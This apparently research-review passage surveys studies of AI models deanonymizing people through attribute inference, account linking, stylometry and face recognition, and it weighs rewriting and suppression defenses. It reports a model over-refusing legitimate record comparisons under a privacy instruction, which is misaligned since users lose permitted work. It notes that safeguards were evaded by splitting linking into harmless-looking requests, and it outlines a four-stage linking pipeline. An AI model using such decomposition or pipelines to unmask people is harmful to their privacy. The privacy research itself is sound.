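The rewriting also lost some of the text's meaning, though less than redaction did. Human readers gave the text 0.79 out of 1 for keeping its meaning after one round and 0.67 after three, compared with 0.47 for the Microsoft tool. Later systems try to make the method cheaper or more private. For example, *GRASP* (2026) trains one small model to do both jobs on the user's own computer.

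Rewriting can change more text than necessary when the guessing model assigns high confidence to a guess the text doesn't support. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) calls these guesses "ghost leaks" and adds a third model to filter them out. *GuardianAgent* (2026) instead compares the words of each guess with those of the original text before allowing a stronger rewrite. This check preserves useful text, but it misses correct inferences that share no words with their evidence, such as "Melbourne" from "hook turn", so the system rewrites riskier texts thoroughly from the start.

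### When the guesser can search the web

GPT-4 had no search engine in these tests. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested whether rewriting also protects people from models that can search the web. From 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, they kept the 53 for which a model with web search had found a likely match, either one person or a small group. They then anonymised these interviews in several ways and had three models try again to identify the interviewees. Identifying a person is a different task from finding a location, but it involves the same kinds of detail.

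| Method | Interviewees identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Redact names, dates and similar details | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Rewrite to hide eight standard attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| Rewrite to hide those and other revealing details | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Replace words at random, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The ranges in the middle column reflect the three guessing models and, in the third row, different versions of the method. The last column shows how many combinations of facts about the interviewee and their views a separate model could still recover.

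The second row uses the method from Staab and colleagues, which looks for attributes such as age, location and occupation. The third uses a system called AURA, which first has a model search the web for other details that could identify the interviewee. For example, an unusual project might identify someone only if a model can search for a web page that describes it. Most of the extra protection comes from including these other details. AURA keeps more information because it then rewrites only the risky passages.

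Removing all the evidence required destroying the text. AURA came close to removing it all while keeping the text intact enough to read, but it was tested against only three models. A stronger model might use details that these three ignored.

### Deleting the posts a model relied on

The rewriting experiments remove every cue that a model can find. A more direct test of aggregation is to remove only the evidence behind one answer and check whether the model still gives that answer. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with a system that extracts facts from a person's posts and records which post each fact came from. GPT-4o then infers an attribute from the facts and cites the ones it used.

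The researchers chose 30 Reddit users whose age or sex the system had inferred correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They deleted the posts the system had cited, rebuilt its collection of facts and had the system infer the attribute again. As a control, they deleted the same number of random posts by the same users. They repeated the test with 30 invented users and more attributes, including location.

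| Posts deleted | Real Reddit users | Invented users |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 88.3% | 80.9% |
| Cited posts | 73.3% | 66.4% |

On the full Reddit data, the system typically cited only about 3% of a user's posts, yet deleting those posts lowered accuracy by about 15 points more than deleting random ones. Deleting random posts also changed some answers, perhaps just because the system had to rebuild its facts. Without this comparison, the effect on Reddit users would have looked almost twice as large.

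Most of the correct inferences nevertheless survived the removal of the cited posts. In a separate test on the Reddit data, GPT-4o inferred the attribute from the cited posts alone in 51.9% of cases, compared with 7.5% for random posts. The histories contained overlapping evidence, like the two statements about the iPhone user's age, so either the cited posts or the remaining ones were often enough.

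These results support the claim that an inference can survive the loss of its main evidence, but mostly for age and sex. Random guesses about sex are right about half the time, so luck accounts for some of the 73.3%. Among the invented users, location was one of the attributes for which accuracy fell most after the cited posts were deleted. That fits the other evidence that locating someone depends more on a few specific cues. The researchers deleted cited posts only once, and repeated rounds might have removed the substitute evidence too.

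### Combining clues as a separate skill

Overlapping evidence helps a model only if it can combine that evidence. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much combining it matters. Their system, Argus, looks through a person's posts and pictures, forms hypotheses, and checks them with tools such as web and map search. It stores clues and unresolved hypotheses in a graph, so an ambiguous place name in one post can become useful when a later post shows a nearby station.

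The test used 50 invented people with ten posts each. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1, with more credit for specific and sensitive facts. Argus scored 0.56 on facts that required clues from several posts. Without the graph it scored 0.38, about the same as a simpler system with the same tools. Removing the graph did not reduce the underlying models' knowledge, so the difference came from how the system tracked and combined clues. Removing the component that collected further evidence also lowered the score, to 0.42, which shows that good organisation could not make up for missing facts.

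A model planned which clues went in which posts, so the clues may fit together more neatly than they would in real people's posts. The experiment also doesn't show that combining clues is a general ability, because the researchers didn't check whether a model that loses this ability gets worse at unrelated tasks.

Even if combining clues is a general ability, weakening it in a model might not prevent the inference. The graph in Argus is ordinary software built around existing models, and similar software could do much of the combining for a model that does it poorly.

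## Linking pseudonymous accounts to people

Linking means matching a pseudonymous account to a named person or to another account the same person runs. People could do this with some kinds of data long before language models existed.

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings from nearly 500,000 subscribers for a competition, after replacing their usernames with random numbers. Some subscribers had also rated the same films under their real names on IMDb, a public film database (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Shmatikov used the IMDb ratings to find known users in the Netflix data, which exposed those users' apparent political preferences.

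Their method scores how similar two records are and gives rare items more weight, because two people who both rated an obscure film are more likely to be the same person than two who both rated a blockbuster. In one later version, the weight of an item is

weight = 1 ÷ log(1 + number of users who have the item)

An item that 9 users share therefore counts four times as much as one that 9,999 users share. The method needs no knowledge of films and very little reasoning, but it needs a table of ratings, and forum comments don't come in that form.

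### Naming Hacker News users

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can link pseudonymous accounts to people using ordinary text. The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles on their account pages. A model summarised each user's posts, removing names, web addresses and other direct identifiers but keeping details such as institutions and interests. The researchers then gave the summary to an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself, and let it search the web.

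The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%) and gave 25 wrong names, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It declined to name most of the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

The agent did worse when people had revealed less. It identified only 9 of 36 Reddit users who had asked for advice on their CVs. Many of the 36 had discussed software work in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects.

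Agents have also identified people who never linked their own accounts. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used the interview collection from the AURA tests and matched 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified 9 of 33 scientists and got 2 wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers, so the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

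### The four stages

A web-searching agent is hard to study because the search engine may be doing much of the work. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system with four separate stages:

- **Extract:** a model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as a profession or a city.
- **Search:** another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and the system picks out the closest candidates.
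- **Reason:** a model compares those candidates with the target and chooses one or none.
- **Calibrate:** the system scores its confidence in each match and discards matches below a threshold.

A higher threshold makes the remaining matches more reliable but leaves fewer of them. The researchers report recall at a given precision. For example, recall at 99% precision is the share of targets the system identifies correctly with the threshold set so that 99% of its answers are right.

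The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to use 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
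| With low-effort reasoning | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With high-effort reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The classical method identified about one person in 987. It was at a disadvantage because it was designed for ratings and could not use anything outside its 332 attributes. In a fairer test, both methods used the same film reviews extracted from Reddit comments. At 99% precision, the language models identified 2.8% of users and the classical method identified none.

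Adding the reasoning stage increased recall tenfold at 99% precision but only doubled it at 90%. Search alone therefore found many of the right accounts, but its confidence score was poor at separating correct matches from wrong ones. That score was the gap between the two closest candidates, while the full system used a model's judgement of the evidence. Much of the tenfold gain seems to come from better identification of the correct matches.

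Judging matches is a form of weighing evidence, so this result supports the general-reasoning hypothesis. But the reasoning stage also adds a model whose own knowledge could help connect two profiles, such as the fact that a certain company has an office in Lisbon. The last two rows of the table are a better test because they use the same model with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning raised recall by 9 percentage points at 99% precision and made no clear difference at 90% precision.

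Reasoning also helped more when there were more candidates. As the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell by 13 points with reasoning and by 21 without it.

### Did the models remember the accounts?

The models had probably seen Hacker News and Reddit posts in training, so they might have recognised some users rather than worked out who they were. Lermen and colleagues argue that memorisation alone can't explain the results, because they improved with more reasoning effort. On the film reviews, high reasoning effort raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision, and from 1.4% to 2.8% at 99% precision.

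This argument rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which a model sees a profile and immediately retrieves the matching account, because extra effort would add little to that. But the argument doesn't rule out reasoning about remembered material. Gekhman and colleagues found, with the kings of Nepal, that reasoning can help a model recall facts it otherwise misses. With more effort, a model might remember other comments by the same user and use them to confirm a match.

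Tests with invented people avoid the problem, because no model could have remembered them. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, created pairs of tables with ten records each, such as a shop's purchase history and a log of anonymous reviews. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. Asked to find that person, GPT-5 succeeded in 85% of cases and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 in 92%. However, having only ten records in each table made the task easy.

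Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix attack on groups of 1,000 real subscribers. The agents had to find a subscriber from a few ratings, some of them off by one star and most with the wrong date. They saw identification numbers instead of film titles, so knowing about cinema would hardly have helped. They could run code but had no web access. The researchers told them roughly what to compare but gave them no matching formula.

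| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 98–99% | 99% | 97% |
| Four | 91–92% | 95% | 97% |
| Two | 56–60% | 79% | 53% |

A fixed formula works as well as a language model when there are eight ratings. How a model handles weak evidence matters much more when there are only two. Claude 4.5 often didn't choose between several plausible candidates, while GPT-5 used small differences in dates and ratings to pick one. Claude's results with two ratings also varied widely between samples, so its average is uncertain.

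The two experiments show that models can link records without memorized information about the people in them. They leave open how much memorization contributes when the people are real and appear in the model's training data.

### When the model lacks the facts

An earlier study, *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), tested whether models could identify people in anonymised court rulings, where the models had no stored knowledge of the person, and in Wikipedia biographies with the names removed. With five guesses per biography, GPT-4 gave at least part of the right name for 71% of them. The researchers had paraphrased the biographies, but this lowered the best open models' scores only slightly, so those models were not relying on the exact wording.

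The models did far worse on the rulings, which came from Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. Only two small models, both trained on legal texts, identified anyone, and they found the same single person among 7,673 rulings. The researchers tried GPT-4 on 50 of the more promising rulings, and it kept answering that the person was not in the text. The researchers suspect its privacy training may have been responsible, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 was unable to identify anyone.

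A smaller experiment gave the models the missing facts. The researchers had identified the people in seven rulings by comparing the rulings with newspaper articles. The models failed on all seven from the ruling alone. When a search system added relevant passages from the articles, GPT-4 identified five people and the older GPT-3.5 identified four, although each gave a full name in only one case. GPT-4 could evidently combine a ruling with news reports, so it had mainly lacked the facts. But seven cases are very few, and the researchers chose them because they already knew that identification was possible.

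Models can now search for such facts themselves. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how much this search adds to what the models remember. They had a model write 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had answered questions on the Reddit forum r/IAmA. They then removed the names and asked other models to identify the interviewees.

Relying on memory alone, without web search, three open models identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees. With search, two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, identified 47–48%, matching the best proprietary models.

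The order of events shows whether a model got a name from search results. In 184 interviews, Kimi K3 searched for the right name before any result had mentioned it. When Wen and Li repeated these interviews without search, it still identified 81% of the people. In other interviews, it searched for the name only after seeing it in a result, and without search it identified 25% of those people.

Here too, more reasoning effort raised accuracy, from 38.9% to 48.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. At high effort, this model was several times more likely to find the right name in its search results than to propose it before it appeared there. The extra effort therefore probably improved the model's ability to find and use evidence more than its recall of people, which supports Lermen and colleagues' reply. But people who invite questions from the public are more likely to appear in training data than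 ordinary anonymous commenters, so both memory and search may help less with typical accounts.

### Easier targets than most

Studies that link accounts to people need subjects whose identities are known, and those people tend to be easy to find. For example, someone who puts a LinkedIn link on their Hacker News account isn't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for this reason.

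They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better, because a cautious system can decline to guess when a profile reveals little. But precision also depends on how many targets have an account in the pool, and in the LinkedIn test all of them did. Suppose a system correctly matches half the people who have an account and wrongly names an account for 1% of those who don't. If only 100 of 10,000 people have an account, the system makes 50 correct matches and 99 wrong ones, so only about a third of its answers are right.

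Lermen and colleagues studied this problem by splitting Reddit histories into an earlier and a later part. They estimate that their system could still identify at least 9% of matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. That would require the system to wrongly name an account for no more than about one in a million people without a match. Their test included about 5,000 such people, far too few to measure a rate that low.

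### Harmless steps and the cost of blocking them

Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably block this kind of linking, because its tasks look like ordinary summarising, searching and ranking. Li got past existing safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking requests.

Removing the abilities behind these steps would make a model much less useful. A model that couldn't summarise a person's messages would be a poor assistant, and one that couldn't compare two descriptions would struggle to find duplicate customer records. Deleting facts about particular people would reduce usefulness less, but a model with web access could look up some of those facts, and the experiments with invented people show that linking can work without them.

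If the developer trained the model to refuse instead, it would be hard to decide which requests the model should refuse. A request to compare two profiles and say whether they belong to the same person is easier to recognise as linking than a request for a summary, and the comparison is also the most valuable step. Blocking only that step would leave someone using Lermen and colleagues' system with search alone, and recall at 99% precision would fall from 45.1% to 4.4%. But that user could still switch to an open model for the comparison, and the best open models matched the proprietary ones in Wen and Li's tests.

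Some people also have good reasons to ask whether two accounts belong to the same person. Business Standard's *LLMs may help fact-checkers track who's behind pseudonymous accounts* describes how investigators could use the same methods to find propaganda accounts run by a single organisation. A model that refused every such request could not help them with this work.

Ko and colleagues tested the effect of one simple restriction, an instruction telling the model to protect privacy. The user asked for an ordinary analysis of the two tables, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, and didn't ask the model to identify anyone. The models sometimes identified people anyway. The last column of the results table gives the suppression cost calculated from these results.

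| Model | Identified the person, before and after | Completed the task, before and after | Suppression cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 97% → 92% | 0.07 |
| o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 82% → 75% | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 87% → 77% | 0.77 |

GPT-5 lost the most usefulness for each point by which the instruction reduced identification, mainly because it had rarely identified anyone without the instruction. Its analysis still got worse, so users lost some usefulness and gained little privacy. Each model had only 60 conversations, so GPT-5's 13% is about eight cases.

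Claude 4.5's task completion fell much more when the user named a customer and asked the model to find that person's anonymous record. The instruction reduced successful identifications from 98% to 3%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 99% to 45%, a suppression cost of 0.57. GPT-5's suppression cost on the same requests was only 0.06. Some of these requests had a legitimate purpose, such as investigating fake reviews, and Ko and colleagues conclude that Claude 4.5 had begun to refuse legitimate comparisons along with the unwanted ones.

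## Recognising authors by their writing style

The systems that link accounts mostly compare what people write about, but writing style can also identify people. Stylometry identifies authors by measuring habits such as sentence length, punctuation and the use of common words like "the" and "but".

### Naming an author and comparing texts

To name the author of an anonymous text, a model must already have learned something that connects a name with writing of this kind. Authorship verification is a different task, in which the model judges whether the same person wrote two texts. This doesn't require a name, and the model may never have come across the author before.

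The term "authorship attribution" can mean naming an author from memory, but researchers also use it for tests that supply the candidates' writing. In *AuthBench* (2026), for example, attribution means finding other texts by the same author in a large collection. Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) describe a similar "one-to-many" test, in which a model picks the most likely match from a list. Both tests are comparisons with more candidates, and a model can do them without knowing who any of the writers are.

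The two hypotheses make different predictions for the two tasks:

| | Famous author | Little-known author | Author who began after the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming, if narrow knowledge decides** | Usually right | Rarely right, however long the model reasons | Never right |
| **Naming, if general reasoning decides** | Usually right | Often right, especially with more reasoning | Never right |
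| **Comparing, if narrow knowledge decides** | Usually right | Little better than chance | Little better than chance |
| **Comparing, if general reasoning decides** | Usually right | Usually right | Usually right |

Tests with famous authors can't show whether a model relies on narrow knowledge or general reasoning, whether the task is to name a text's author or to compare texts. Naming tests with new authors can't show this either, because without a search tool the model can't work out the name of someone it has never encountered. Naming tests are informative when the authors are little known, and comparison tests are informative with any unfamiliar author.

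### Models that have read only one author

The purest case of narrow knowledge is a model trained only on one author's books. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained such models for eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model was a very small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, trained from scratch on 643,041 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly half a million words.

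The researchers held back one book by each author and measured how well every model predicted it, token by token:

loss = − average of log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A low loss means that the model predicted the text well. The researchers attributed each book to the author whose model had the lowest loss. They repeated the experiment ten times with different samples and were right every time.

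The researchers then retrained the models on altered texts to see which kinds of words mattered. With only content words, such as nouns and verbs, the models reliably distinguished six of the eight authors. With only function words, such as "the" and "of", they distinguished five. With every word replaced by its part of speech, they distinguished three. Subject matter therefore helped, but function words alone were enough to distinguish most of these authors.

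These models can hardly have had any general reasoning ability, so knowledge of an author's writing can be enough for a model to recognise that author. However, the test was easy, because there were only eight candidates and the models had a whole book to judge.

### Comparing texts by unfamiliar authors

Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, tested authorship verification on more than 150,000 pairs of German texts from a fan fiction website. They trained Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on labelled pairs and tested it on pairs by other authors. The model could therefore learn from the training pairs how to compare styles, but not how any of the test authors wrote.

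The researchers also tried to prevent the model from relying on topic by taking texts with the same author from different stories, reviews of different stories or different forum threads. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best scores were 0.89 for pairs of reviews, 0.80 for stories and 0.78 for forum posts.

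The researchers did not fully control for topic. They left subject words in the texts, and an author may write several stories about the same fictional world. But a version of Gemma trained on mixed material still scored 0.77 when comparing a review with a forum post, whose subjects probably overlap less. F1 fell by up to 0.21 as the gap between the two texts grew towards ten years.

A model may not need labelled pairs of texts to recognise an author's style. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to words to measure how well the style of one text carries over to another. This method was much better at verifying authorship than directly asking a model of similar size, and it improved further with more computation on each pair.

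Both studies support the prediction that comparison doesn't depend on knowing the author. But it still requires broad knowledge of the language as well as reasoning, because noticing that two texts share an unusual phrase requires knowing which phrases are unusual.

### SALA with and without its database

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested how much an author database helps a model whose reasoning stays the same. Their method, SALA, measures features of news articles such as average word length, sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that occur only once. GPT-4.1 then uses these measurements and a short description of the style to estimate how likely it is that two articles have the same author.

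The system can draw on a database of authors with up to 500 articles by each. Without the database, it searches the web for candidates and samples of their writing.

| | Without database | With database |
|---|---|---|
| True author among 20 candidates found | 1.2% | 78.1% |
| True author among 100 candidates found | 21.1% | 93.1% |
| F1 with one suspect and 10 samples | 0.645 | 0.674 |
| F1 with one suspect and 500 samples | – | 0.827 |
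| True author ranked first, with no suspects given | 0% | 7.8% |

The database helped most with finding candidate authors. It barely improved judgements about a single suspect when the number of samples stayed at ten. Most of the improvement in those judgements came from having more of the suspect's writing, and it levelled off at around 300 articles.

GPT-4.1 compared styles poorly without the measurements. When Zhang and Zhang asked it to compare the articles directly, it scored 0.5 without the database, because it kept labelling the two styles as different. With 500 samples it scored 0.681, compared with 0.827 for SALA. Much of SALA's success therefore came from a large corpus and simple counting, which ordinary software can do.

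Not all of that success was due to personal style. The database search looks for similar keywords and content, so it finds candidates partly by topic. Some features, such as the number of different words, also increase with article length. A journalist whose newspaper prints only short articles might therefore be easy to distinguish from one who writes long ones, even if their prose is much the same.

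### Naming the writers of unpublished texts

In April 2026 Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had tested o3 on photos, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from writing she had never published. Her article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, describes five texts: the opening of a political column, a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Opus 4.7 named her as the author of all five. It needed 125 words of the column and about 500 of the novel. She got the same answer for the column through Anthropic's programming interface, and a friend got it on another computer, so the model probably did not get her name from her account details.

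Other writers repeated the test. According to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude could name her from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the test also worked on part of a 2019 book by the journalist Tom Chivers, but this is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

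These examples are a few texts by people who write for a living. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. One of the researchers had helped chair the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and had access to 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 people. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Given a single review, with no search tool or list of candidates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 5%.

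The models could not have memorised these reviews, but they could have learned about the reviewers from other texts. To test this, the researchers gave each model only a person's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it had rated 0, but it named the correct reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3.

The pattern was similar for fiction. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed every story whose author had more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, but only 4% of stories whose author had no profile there. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed none of 91 stories by authors whose names it didn't know.

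Desai and colleagues don't report a separate result for authors who began publishing after the models' training cutoff. The closest group is Reddit users who had not posted in a particular forum during the previous year, although some may have been active elsewhere on the site. Opus 5.5 named none of these users, and Fable 5.2 named 2%.

### What more reasoning adds

Little-known authors are the cases that can separate the hypotheses, and the results for them are mixed. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 comments from 216 Reddit accounts at several levels of reasoning effort:

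| How well Fable 5.2 said it knew the account | Right at low effort | Right at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Very well | 88.1% | 89.0% |

More reasoning made no real difference for accounts the model knew very well, and could do little for accounts it didn't know. It helped most with those in between, although the "a little" group contained only 19 accounts. Desai and colleagues think the extra reasoning helps the model recall authors it only faintly remembers, as it does with rare facts, but it might also help the model use clues in the comment.

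One informal test suggests that models use both narrow knowledge and general reasoning to recognise authors. Järviniemi, in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, gave the model the same text 30 times. It answered "Olli Järviniemi" 12 times, "Oliver Järviniemi" once and "Kaj Sotala", the name of another Finnish writer, 17 times. In many of his other experiments, the model nearly always guessed one of three people from Finland or Estonia who write on the forum LessWrong. Opus 4.7 seems to have used signs of the author's nationality to rule out candidates, but it could choose only among writers it had already learned about.

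### Style, subject or biography

A model can name an author correctly by using the subject or biographical details rather than the style. Piper's column was about politics and her progress report was about education, and she has written publicly on both. Her essay mentioned competitive debating, which is another possible clue. The film review is better evidence that the model recognised her style, since she had never published one. McArdle removed some biographical details from a eulogy for her mother, and Claude could still identify McArdle as the author from some passages, but the remaining details may have helped.

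The forum post *Claude knows who you are* describes a stricter test. A little-known blogger wrote two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject they had hardly ever mentioned online, and Opus 4.7 still identified the blogger. But one person who replied had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came from familiar subjects rather than style. In a follow-up on the next version of the model, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, the blogger reports that Opus 4.8 often refused to guess and never guessed correctly, though another writer found that it could still identify them from 500 words of an unpublished post.

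Desai and colleagues measured how much subject matter helps a model identify authors, using 34 new research papers. They gave Opus 5.5 part of the information about each paper and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases with five keywords, and in 53% with the title and abstract. When it had the full text and had to name the author, it was right for 76% of the papers. So for most of the papers it identified, knowing who works on what may have been enough. The remaining gap isn't all due to style, because the full text also contains more technical detail and sometimes cites the authors' earlier work.

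Reviewers can reveal their identity by citing their own work. Among 1,559 published peer reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those with such a citation and 17% of the rest. But only 106 reviews had one, so self-citation can't explain most of the successes.

Paraphrasing is the opposite test because it changes the style but keeps the content. The researchers had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise who wrote them, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the authors again.

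| | Original text | Paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews, both models | 41% | 15–16% |
| Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Stories, Argon | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers, Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |

Wording seems to matter a great deal in peer reviews and very little in research papers. But the private reviews came from only six people, so that result may not apply to reviewers in general. The drop after rewriting may also exaggerate the role of style, because a rewrite can lose details and models rarely name the right person for a text that looks AI-written.

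*Truesight*, a proposal for testing this ability, suggests paraphrasing, masking names and shuffling sentences. Telling the model to ignore the topic is easier, but the model may not comply. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) includes such an instruction in its verification prompt.

As with photos, the reasons models give for their guesses don't settle whether they rely on narrow knowledge or general reasoning. Piper is associated with the effective altruism movement, and Claude justified one of its guesses to her by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed. She doubts that they do.

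### Would removing an author's writing protect them?

Removing everything a person has written from the training data would probably make a model much worse at naming that person from a new text. The near-zero scores for unfamiliar authors suggest this. But Desai and colleagues only compared people who were more or less familiar to the models. They didn't remove anyone's writing and retrain a model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

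A model trained without an author's writing could still learn about her from what other people had written. Colleagues cite a scientist's papers and describe her research, and a model could use this to connect her with a new paper on the same problem. Piper also found that when Opus 4.7 couldn't name a friend who had published little, it named other members of the friend's social circle. A model might therefore reveal which group a person belongs to even without having seen their writing.

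Suppressing what a model knows about a single author should have little effect on its other abilities, because few tasks depend on one person's forum comments. Protecting everyone this way would weaken those abilities much more. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a Reddit forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may include more programming forums in their training data because these improve a model's coding. If so, the comments that expose these programmers are also some of the most useful for training.

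Removing the usernames but keeping the comments might preserve more useful knowledge. The model could still learn about C++, but it would have less opportunity to connect a style with a name. None of these studies tried this approach. It would leave in names within the text, such as signatures and replies that address someone directly, and no change to the training data would affect models that people have already downloaded.

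Removal offers almost no protection when someone can put writing samples in the prompt. An employer trying to identify who wrote an anonymous complaint already has the employees' emails. The model only has to compare them with the complaint, and Kiefer and colleagues' results show that this can work for authors who were not in the training pairs. SALA's database has the same effect because it supplies an author's writing from outside the model.

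In this case, the number of other suspects protects the employee. With 500 samples from each suspect, SALA's F1 was 0.827 for one suspect, 0.595 for three and 0.363 for ten. Those figures come from GPT-4.1, which is much older than the models Desai and colleagues tested, so a current model might distinguish ten suspects better.

Changing the anonymous text helps against both naming and comparison. Zhang and Zhang had their system list the features that identified an author and then rewrite the article to change them. This lowered SALA's F1 for one suspect from 0.827 to 0.561, close to guessing, whereas an ordinary paraphrase lowered it only to 0.762. Trying instead to remove a model's ability to compare styles would also make it a worse editor, because matching a new paragraph to the rest of a document requires the same ability.

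## Recognising people from their faces

A model can identify a person in a photo in three ways. It can recognise a face that appeared with a name in its training data. It can compare the photo with another photo of a known person. It can also use evidence other than the face, such as a name badge, a uniform or the place. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a woman at a conference. A model might name her because her picture has appeared in many news stories, because the user also uploaded her employer's staff page, or because her badge is legible.

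The model needs stored knowledge of the woman only to name her from memory. If a developer deleted that knowledge, the model could still compare her photo with the staff page or read her badge.

Comparing results for famous people and strangers helps to tell these abilities apart. A model should name people more reliably if its training data contained more captioned photos of them. But if matching depends only on comparing what is visible, it should work equally well for strangers and film stars. Fame also makes no difference to how easy someone's badge is to read.

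### Naming a face from memory

*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test of whether a person was in a model's training data. The researchers used CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They gave it up to 30 photos of a person and 1,000 possible names, and recorded which name scored highest for each photo. They repeated this with 21 caption wordings, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If the right name was the most common choice under at least one wording, they concluded that the person was in the training data. Random guessing would give the right name for one photo in 1,000 on average.

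To check the method, the researchers trained their own CLIP models on a dataset of 2.8 million images whose captions used general words such as "actor" in place of names. They added captioned photos of 100 celebrities and left out another 100. With 75 photos of each added celebrity in the training data, the test detected over 95% of them. With ten photos each it detected about two-thirds, and with one photo each 24.9%. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of those left out.

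Because the researchers chose whom to include, this is strong evidence that naming depends on stored pairs of faces and names. Naming also seems to require little general ability, since the small models could name people but identified only 14–21% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test. CLIP models trained on 400 million images identified 63–73%.

The researchers also tested those larger CLIP models on 144 people who each appeared fewer than 300 times among the 400 million images. The test detected about 70% of them, including roughly three in five of those with only 25 to 50 appearances. It made no false detections, but the researchers could find only eight people who were missing from the data, which is too few to estimate the error rate reliably. Choosing from a list of names is also easier than naming someone unprompted, so a chatbot that sees the same photo might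 not produce the name.

### Famous and less famous people

Researchers rarely know how many photos of a person a model has seen, so they often use fame as a substitute. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this for text, reporting a strong correlation between how often names appear in an open training collection and how popular their subjects are on Wikipedia. In image data, a few people dominate. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes a search of a web-scraped image dataset for about 48,000 well-known people. Nearly all turned up, with an average of only two or three images per name, but Donald Trump appeared far more often than anyone else.

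Models' ability to name people follows the same pattern. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* (2025), the best model named 93% of international celebrities, but no model named more than 18% of German ones. German faces are no harder to see, so the most likely explanation is that the training data contained fewer captioned photos of them.

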